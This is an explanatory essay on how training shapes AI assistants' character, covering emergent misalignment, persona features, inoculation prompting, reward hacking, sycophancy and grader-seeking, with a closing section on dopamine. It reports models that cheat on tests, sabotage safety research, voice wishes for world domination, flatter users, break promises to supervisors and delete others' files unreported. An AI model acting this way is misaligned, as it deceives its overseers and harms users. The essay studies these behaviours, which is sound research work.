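If training examples are evidence about a character, a narrow set of bad examples should change behaviour far outside its subject. Betley and colleagues found such an effect in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic answers to general questions too, and that the effect was most marked in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Some answers expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on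 secure code did not have this effect.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same thing with wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

An invented example shows how the persona selection model explains this. Suppose the network starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant. Each time the Assistant inserts a flaw nobody asked for, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how often such a character would do that, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

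| The Assistant is | Before | Inserts a flaw unasked | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97% | 1% of the time | 52% | 3% |
| Careless | 2% | 20% of the time | 21% | 24% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% of the time | 27% | 74% |

A malicious character would give malicious answers on other subjects as well, so the effect spreads.

The explanation depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If careless programmers insert such flaws 80% of the time, the probability of the malicious hypothesis rises to 16% after two examples but falls below 1% after ten, and the model should end up merely incompetent. If Betley and colleagues had found only incompetence, the theory could have explained that too. Another of their experiments is harder to explain either way. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th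 century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. It is hard to think of a common kind of modern writer who would do both.

Emergent misalignment can result from training with rewards as well as from training on written examples. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and conveys far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the network already represented the bad character and that little information was needed to elicit it.

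Prior safety training made little difference under imitation, but under reward the version without it became considerably more misaligned. The sampling argument predicts this, since a model without safety training produces more bad behaviour to reinforce.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that expresses activations as a sum of a few *features* from a dictionary of about two million. Each feature has its own direction, and many match a recognisable concept. The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, steered with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

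The most effective feature was the "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. In pretraining documents, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, which is close to what the persona selection model predicts. When training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment.

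In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers made 17–35% of the models' replies to open-ended questions misaligned. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, and features for refusal and for being an assistant became less active. In Gemma 3, adding a single feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or evil assistant made 62% of replies misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning had. Adding randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never made replies misaligned.

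Vetter and colleagues infer that features present before this fine-tuning must come from pretraining. But all four models had already been through post-training, which could also have produced these features. For example, a feature for jailbreak requests could have formed during safety training, which often includes such requests.

The researchers also tried to trace the features to human writing. They searched a million web documents, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data, for those that activated the harmful features most. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did.

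The experiment shows that text can strongly activate a feature without bringing out the corresponding behaviour. The persona selection model can explain this, because it treats a villainous reply to a user as evidence about the Assistant, unlike a villain's speech on a web page. The experiment doesn't show whether the features would have formed without stories about villains, since testing that would require pretraining on different text.

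### Asking for the bad behaviour

The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to have the user ask for insecure code in the training examples. Writing it is then a sign of obedience rather than malice. In the invented example, all three characters would insert the flaw about equally often, so training would hardly change their probabilities. Betley and colleagues had already found that insecure code didn't cause broad misalignment when the request gave an educational reason for it.

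In the general method, *inoculation prompting*, developers add a line to the training prompts that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, describes the same fix for a model that learned to cheat. It compares training without the added line to learning to bully, and training with it to learning to play a bully in a school play.

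Later experiments showed that this protection was incomplete. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained with the educational reason still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it. Telling them that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity also brought back some of the broad misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. The model later misbehaved when given some harmless instructions, including one that described it as a direct, honest assistant.

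*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. More of the bad behaviour returns when a prompt produces activations closer to those of the training prompt, and this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity in wording does.

Such results are consistent with the theory's third claim, because the conversation helps determine which Assistant appears. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to behave badly after prompts that resemble its training prompts. An instruction to be honest has the same form as the instruction to be evil but nearly the opposite meaning. If meaning alone determined the character, the honesty instruction should have brought out a good one, so this result somewhat favours the simpler explanation.

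### From inherited features to inherited dispositions

The argument from these findings to the persona selection model is that base models represent traits and characters, post-trained models keep those representations, and the representations control how the Assistant behaves. Post-training therefore selects and refines a character instead of building one.

The early directions in Olmo 3 and the moral concepts in all seven base models support the first step well. The second step is also well supported, as far as anyone has looked, since sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version. However, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned later, so researchers could be finding mainly the inherited ones. The tools can add to this bias. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder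 on pretraining text, where a feature that appears only in conversations with an assistant would seldom be active.

In a 2025 study that Marks and colleagues cite, less than 1% of features existed only after post-training. These features often concern refusals, replies to false information, and questions about the model's emotions, all of which are conspicuous in the behavior of released models. A small number of new features could therefore account for much of what users notice.

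For the third step, steering shows that a feature can control behaviour, but not that fine-tuning changed behaviour through that feature. Subtracting the toxic persona from misaligned models is better evidence, since it removed behaviour that training had produced. But Vetter and colleagues found that the features whose activity rose most during fine-tuning were no better at causing misalignment than others on their list. The features that caused it most effectively in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to remove it consistently from the fine-tuned versions. Several features may be able to cause the same bad behaviour, so the one researchers find may not be the one training used.

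The last step is the most problematic for the question of dispositions. A direction inherited from pretraining shows that a trait was possible before post-training, but not that it was common then or that it depends on the corpus. Selecting a character during post-training can be nearly the whole cause of how a model behaves, even if the pretrained model could already produce that character.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) derives a testable prediction from the theory: questioning the base model should reveal a lot about how the post-trained model behaves. On the strongest version of the theory, it should reveal everything. That version is hard to reconcile with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the same base model took different political stances after SFT on different data, and Marks and colleagues don't defend it.

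Some details of behaviour point to pretraining text. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and no reward in Claude's training seems likely to have favoured it. The result shows where the content came from but not that Claude tends to have secret goals, because the opening phrase had already introduced one.

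### Coin flips that favour the Assistant

Marks and colleagues found a case where post-training changed the network's predictions about something other than the Assistant, which should not happen if post-training changed only the network's picture of the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, cut off just before the result. One task is a simple probability problem, which ranked among the model's most preferred tasks in Anthropic's earlier tests. The other, which ranked among its least preferred, is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply.

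In 88% of cases, the model continued with the coin result that selects the probability problem, and in 1% it continued with the other result. The researchers made 50 versions by combining five preferred tasks with five unpreferred ones and swapping heads and tails, and found a systematic bias towards the preferred task. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

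The network is predicting the user's words, and the result of a coin flip does not depend on the Assistant's preferences, so post-training had affected more than the Assistant's own lines. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may now predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. The Assistant's traits could also have spread to everything the network writes, which would be unsurprising because the same weights produce all of its text.

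Alternatively, if the unpreferred tasks are mostly harmful, like the one in the example, the model may simply have learned to steer any text away from harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time the researchers gave it the opening of a document on producing anthrax, which had no user or assistant in it. Repeating the coin flips with tedious but harmless tasks would help separate these explanations.

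These cases are exceptions, since post-trained models still behave much like base models on most text outside a chat. For example, given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued as if the request were part of a data file.

### What might stand behind the character

The coin flips are relevant to a dispute about whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a spectrum of views, three of which imply different outcomes as developers use more reward training.

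| View | What stands behind the Assistant | What more reward training should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Alien agent | A network with goals of its own, which plays the Assistant as a means to them | Behaviour that no character explains, especially in unfamiliar situations |
| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters | Switches that serve whatever the reward favoured, with each reply still in character |
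| Neutral simulator | Nothing with goals | Changes in the Assistant's traits and skill, with little new agency elsewhere |

People often picture the alien agent as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The RLHF Book, an online course on post-training, recounts a March 2023 dispute in which one writer asked why there should be a real creature under the mask rather than just more masks. Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. But this argument applies to any simulator and doesn't show that the thing beneath has goals.

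The router is less familiar but perhaps a more practical concern. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so the product would deceive its users even though no character was lying, and a detector built to recognise the internal signs of a lying character might miss it. Similarly, a network trained to hold users' attention could keep changing characters until one worked, even if no character wanted attention.

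Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that characters explain most behaviour. The first is that post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new. The evidence they cite is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new ciphers of kinds that are uncommon in pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mostly draws on what models learned in pretraining. But when Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, the models seemed to gain a new ability. Both studies concern capabilities, but they matter here because a training stage that can build a new skill might also build a new way of pursuing goals.

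The second reason is that reusing characters is easy. A network that has learned to predict people pursuing many different aims already has flexible machinery for pursuing aims, and post-training mostly requires it to behave like a helpful, knowledgeable person. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers instead of producing each from scratch. The comparison still allows for large changes, since a wing is recognisably a forelimb but does something no ancestral forelimb did. Long reward training might likewise turn the Assistant into a character unlike any in the corpus without adding a second agent behind it. Its origin would then be little help in predicting its conduct.

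Reward alone can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters, as it did in networks that started from random weights and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more post-training will give a network more opportunity to develop agency outside its characters, particularly on tasks that no human-like character would perform, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings. However, each new training corpus contains more text about earlier AI assistants, which gives later models an existing character to reuse.

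A more sceptical essay, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, argues that even a good character wouldn't develop into a superintelligence with the values people would converge on, because its training doesn't resemble how people learn and grow.

Marks and colleagues write that the theory did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression they did not measure. Researchers could measure it by repeating the coin-flip test and counting new features at intervals during one long run of reward training. If the neutral-simulator view is right, the test results and the feature count should both level off while the Assistant keeps improving at its tasks.

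## Habits traced to reward training in released models

Companies that release models can inspect evidence that outside researchers rarely see, including reward signals, training data and records of how millions of people use the product. They can sometimes trace a model's odd habit to a single reward signal. OpenAI did this for a habit of mentioning goblins, which is easy to count.

### How the goblins spread

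After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked them to check for that too. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem especially alarming until GPT-5.4, when the company and its users noticed an even bigger one.

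ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time. The instruction for the "Nerdy" one was to be playful, undercut pretension and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The instruction partly explains this because it encourages whimsy. But OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reward-training responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy signal tended to score responses with either word higher.

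The words became more common, as Shapira and colleagues' covariance result predicts, although the signal was supposed to measure playfulness. The 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was, but a small advantage can have a large effect over a long training run.

The signal applied only to responses written under the Nerdy instruction, but OpenAI found that the creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion in responses written without it. The habit could have spread because the network uses the same weights with and without the instruction. If training raised the logit of "goblin" by 2.3 in every context, the word would become about ten times as likely, whether it started at one in a thousand or one in a million. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain why the proportions were similar.

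### From reward to imitation data

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses mention creatures, so the model mentions them more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's responses as SFT examples, which strengthens the habit. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

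The same thing may have happened between DeepSeek R1 and Olmo 3, but here one company trained both models. A researcher who had only GPT-5.5's checkpoints might see the goblins appear during SFT and attribute them to imitation. That would be right about GPT-5.5 but would not explain how goblins got into the SFT examples. Once the examples contain goblins, a model can learn the habit from them without a reward.

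OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which tells the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's question clearly calls for it.

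These fixes weren't a controlled test of whether the reward signal caused the habit. Mentions of goblins dropped in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that change removed an instruction that encouraged them and didn't alter the model's weights. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data at the same time, so if a later model didn't mention goblins, it would be unclear which of those two changes had worked. The cleanest test would be to retrain GPT-5.4 without the signal. The case for reward training as the cause is still strong, because OpenAI identified a specific scorer, showed that it usually favoured outputs containing the words, and saw the words become more common as the model trained on it.

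Pretraining made the goblin habit possible, since the models presumably learned the word from fairy tales and fantasy games. They may also have learned that nerdy people talk about such things. But they used the word so often mostly because of reward, directly in GPT-5.4 and through imitation in GPT-5.5. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If that includes GPT-5.1, a new pretraining corpus can't explain why mentions of goblins increased at its launch.

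Case reports like this one probably make reward look more important than it is. Developers investigate a habit when it differs from the previous version or from other models. A habit that every model inherits from much the same web text doesn't stand out, so nobody reports it. The method also favours habits that leave a searchable trace, such as a particular word. If the Nerdy signal had made the model slightly more condescending, OpenAI couldn't have found that with a word search.

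### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's earlier case is more serious, but the company was less sure of the cause. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

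OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

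A new reward signal can reverse the effect of an old one. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 lower than a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.2 lower overall. If the main signal's weight drops to 60% and both signals' scores stay the same, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher, and reward training starts to make flattery more common.

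OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem. None of them tested for sycophancy, and their results looked good. A small user trial also went well, but the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they are open to the same bias as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because the trial users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

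The previous version of GPT-4o was less sycophantic, so something in the update must have caused the change, and reward is the most likely cause. Comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the rollback reversed all of the update's changes at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

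If OpenAI is right about the primary reward signal, the model already had some tendency to flatter, and reward had been suppressing it. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that open models become sycophantic largely before preference training. OpenAI's account also implies that reward can cause a habit either by encouraging it or by ceasing to discourage it, and a developer who looks only for a signal that favours flattery could miss the second cause.

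### Cheating and what came with it

Reward can teach a model to cheat as well as to flatter. If a program that checks whether code works has gaps, a model that exploits one gets the same reward as a model that writes working code. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four scenarios with weaknesses of this sort. In all four, models learned to exploit the weakness during ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told to cheat.

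Marks and colleagues describe a study, published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which learning to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning led a version of Claude to also sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Reward explains the cheating, but it is harder to see how it could explain the other behavior, since wanting to rule the world doesn't help a model pass a programming test.

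Marks and colleagues argue that the model learned to connect cheating with malice during pretraining, and they explain emergent misalignment after training on insecure code the same way. People who cheat are more likely than average to be subversive or malicious, so the cheating counts as evidence about the Assistant's character. Here the model produced the bad examples itself and reward training reinforced them, whereas in the insecure-code experiments people had selected the examples for it to imitate.

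The best evidence for this argument is that inoculation prompting stopped the cheating from leading to wider misconduct. Once the training prompts asked for the cheating, Claude no longer expressed a desire for world domination. The wider misconduct therefore seems to depend on what cheating implies about the character of whoever does it, an association a network would learn from text.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the same study as evidence for a rival explanation, that training on cheating teaches a model to pursue the approval of the grader, the process that scores its output, as a goal distinct from doing the task. Asking for the cheat brings what the developer wants closer to what the grader rewards, so this explanation also predicts that the request will help. The talk of world domination fits the first explanation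 better, because it is an unlikely way to win a grader's approval, while sabotage could fit either.

Researchers could test the argument about pretraining more directly with the method that Tice and colleagues used. They would pretrain one model on text in which cheats are otherwise decent people and another on unaltered text, then reward both for cheating. If pretraining is why models link cheating with malice, the first model should cheat without becoming malicious. Until someone runs this test, the argument is a plausible inference from the effect of the request.

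Anthropic has focused its response on the reward. After a later investigation of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also said that this kind of cheating gets harder to reduce as models advance.

### Why released models differ so much

All models cheat at least to some extent, as would be expected if reward training taught them to, but at very different rates. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

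| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order near the top is uncertain. But they can't explain the difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from the same company.

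Google's reward training may have improved between the two models, but they probably differ in several other ways that could also matter. One possible difference is the SFT data they learned to imitate. Google DeepMind found that two earlier Gemini models already behaved much the same way on a cheating test after SFT alone. If that holds for later models, a change in the SFT data could account for much of the gap.

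Ability is another possible explanation, since a weaker model has more reason to look for a shortcut. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found little support for this in its tests, in which models had to break into a simulated computer system within stated limits. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often. AISI concludes that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including how they train it to behave well. That training can use examples, reward or both, so the conclusion doesn't settle which is responsible.

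Models may also interpret the rules differently. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, which suggests that much of it came from models treating anything the prompt didn't forbid as allowed. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more when warned, so misunderstanding doesn't explain all of it.

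What an agent has recently seen also affects how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The same models produced both figures, so the 38-point difference came from context. A cheating rate therefore depends on the situation as well as the model, and Gray Swan's figures might be different with other prompts or teammates.

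Gray Swan uses a broad definition. For example, in one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. Training that rewards finished work could produce this behavior, but so could ordinary carelessness with other people's files.

The tracker is therefore good evidence that different developers' models can have very different dispositions after broadly similar kinds of training, but weak evidence about which stage made the difference. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on each model's intermediate versions.

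### Reward without any pretraining

Some systems have no pretraining. The networks that learned chess and Go from random weights were trained without human games, so their persistent pursuit of a win came from reward and the rules.

A program can learn Go from nothing because one side wins every game, so even random play gives a useful signal from the first game. A language model with random weights, choosing among 50,000 tokens at random, would have about a one in 10<sup>47</sup> chance of writing a particular ten-token sentence. Many sentences might deserve a reward, but sampling would still hardly ever find one. Reward training can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour without a corpus, but in language it needs something else to get it started.

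A simpler game shows that reward doesn't always instil the goal its designers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. The scorer worked correctly, but the levels never distinguished the two goals. Prompts play a similar role in training a language model, so the same reward can produce different dispositions depending on which prompts developers use.

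### More reward training

Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did a few years ago. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an era of scaling up pretraining from 2018 to 2023, followed by a shift to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. According to SemiAnalysis, post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove OpenAI's progress for 18 months.

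Exact figures for how compute is split between predictive and reward training are hard to find. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The rest went into Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the open base model it started from. The 85% probably includes some predictive training. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor continued pretraining the previous version on code-heavy text before applying reinforcement learning. Rush adds that better prediction at the first stage led to better results at the second.

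The compute used in a training stage is also a poor measure of its influence on the model. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating long attempts, each of which may receive only a single score. More reward training should mainly change habits that affect the reward, so a developer could use most of its compute on mathematics and code and barely change the model's political opinions, which don't affect its scores.

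Paying attention to the grader is a habit that affects reward almost everywhere. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this habit at several points in a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training.

A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore had to separate the two. They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while users or developers want a different style, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

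grader gap = (how often the model uses the style when it believes graders reward it) − (how often it uses the style when it believes graders reward the opposite)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that instead follows its users or developers has a negative gap. The researchers chose documents over a statement in the prompt because a model may treat such a statement as false or identify it as a test.

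Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between other authorities, such as users and developers, its preference between them changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints had therefore not simply become better at absorbing documents or more obedient in general.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

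| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Graders reward finishing the task, and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Graders reward honesty, and OpenAI's leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Grader gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could be more or less honest than the early one, depending on what it believed about the grader. Reward training mainly changed the model's reason for keeping promises, so a simple count of broken promises would have missed this dependence.

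Training a model specifically to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat. That version's average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly changed far less.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a disposition grows with the amount of reward training, but it comes mainly from a single run, and the trend's strength varied between tests. It also doesn't rule out a contribution from pretraining. Web text includes many students who write what the examiner wants to read, so reward training could have selected a character who cares about the grader from those the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues worry that longer post-training might instead make models less like any character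 in the corpus. A growing grader gap is compatible with both explanations.

The trend also doesn't mean that released models must get worse. OpenAI's current models have probably had much more reinforcement learning than o3, yet GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least on Gray Swan's test. Safety training may have removed the tendency, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that tries to please graders can score well on a safety test by working out what the test rewards. Gray Swan's test can't distinguish a model that has stopped trying to please graders from one that has become better at it. Fine-tuning two copies of the released model on opposite documents might reveal the difference.

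## What dopamine teaches when there is no reward

Developers can say what a reward signal measures because they build the scorer, but researchers have to infer from experiments what the brain's teaching signals measure, and they disagree about dopamine. The leading account for almost thirty years has been that short bursts of dopamine signal unexpected reward. But animals also learn that one neutral sound follows another, and experiments on rats suggest that dopamine drives some of this learning too.

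### Reward prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. Many of these neurons sit in the ventral tegmental area, a small part of the midbrain, and release dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in learning and in choosing actions. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague described how such neurons behave in macaques. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that 55–80% of the neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for reward appeared. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and a fully expected reward did not change their firing.

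This pattern closely matches a quantity in temporal difference learning, an algorithm that computer scientists had developed in the 1980s. The quantity is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, gives the usual formula:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward, *V*(now) is the future reward the animal expects in its present situation, and *V*(next) is what it expects in the next. The constant γ, slightly below one, makes delayed reward count for less. After each step, *V*(now) changes by αδ, where α is a learning rate.

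Suppose a tone comes before a food pellet worth 1. Take γ as 1 and α as 0.2, and suppose that three earlier trials have raised the tone's value to 0.49. The tone starts without warning, when the rat expects nothing, so the error at that moment is 0.49 − 0 = 0.49. When the pellet arrives, the error is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. The tone's value then rises by 0.2 × 0.51, to 0.59. Over many trials, the error moves from the pellet to the tone:

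| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the pellet | Tone's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 21, pellet withheld | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.79 |

The formula also explains *blocking*, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If a tone already predicts food perfectly and the experimenter adds a light, the rat learns little about the light, because the food is expected and the error is therefore zero. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

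Researchers call the number attached to the tone a *cached*, or stored, value. It is inflexible because it contains no information about what the tone leads to. If the pellets later make the rat ill, the value stays high until the rat hears the tone and gets a pellet again. A rat that remembers which food follows the tone can lose interest immediately. Learning stored values is called *model-free*, and learning which events follow which is called *model-based*, after the animal's internal map, or "model", of its surroundings.

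### A cue that never came before food

In *sensory preconditioning*, an animal learns about a cue before there is any reward to learn about. The procedure dates from 1939 and usually has three phases:

| Phase | What the rat experiences |
|---|---|
| Preconditioning | Sound A then sound B, and sound C then sound D, with no food |
| Conditioning | B then food, and D then nothing |
| Probe test | A alone and C alone, with no food |

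In the probe test, rats check the food cup more during A than during C, although food has never followed either sound. They must have learned that A leads to B and used that link once B came to signal food.

Stored value can't explain this. During preconditioning, all rewards and values are zero, so the errors are also zero and A's value doesn't change. During conditioning, B gains value, but A is absent, and the standard rule updates only cues that are present. So A has the same value as C at the start of the probe test. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) argue on these grounds that treating dopamine as a signal for stored value greatly limits its role in more complex learning.

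The order of the phases matters. If the rat learns that B predicts food *before* it hears A followed by B, then B already has value when it follows A. This produces a positive prediction error, so A gains value too. The standard account easily explains this reversed procedure, called *second-order conditioning*.

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) tested whether dopamine neurons respond to a cue like A by recording from the ventral tegmental area of 14 rats during this task. They identified probable dopamine neurons by their short bursts of firing when a cue began and when food arrived. Earlier work had shown that this pattern identifies dopamine neurons very reliably.

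During conditioning, the neurons' largest response moved from the food to B, as the standard account predicts. In the probe test, the 52 probable dopamine neurons also fired more to A than to C. The more a neuron's response differed between A and C, the more it tended to differ between B and D (a correlation of 0.63). The neurons fired somewhat to C too, perhaps because the rats hadn't heard it for days. But A was equally unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity can't explain the stronger response to A.

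The result shows that dopamine neurons can reflect a link that the rat has inferred. But it comes from the end of the task, so it doesn't show that dopamine helped the rat learn the link.

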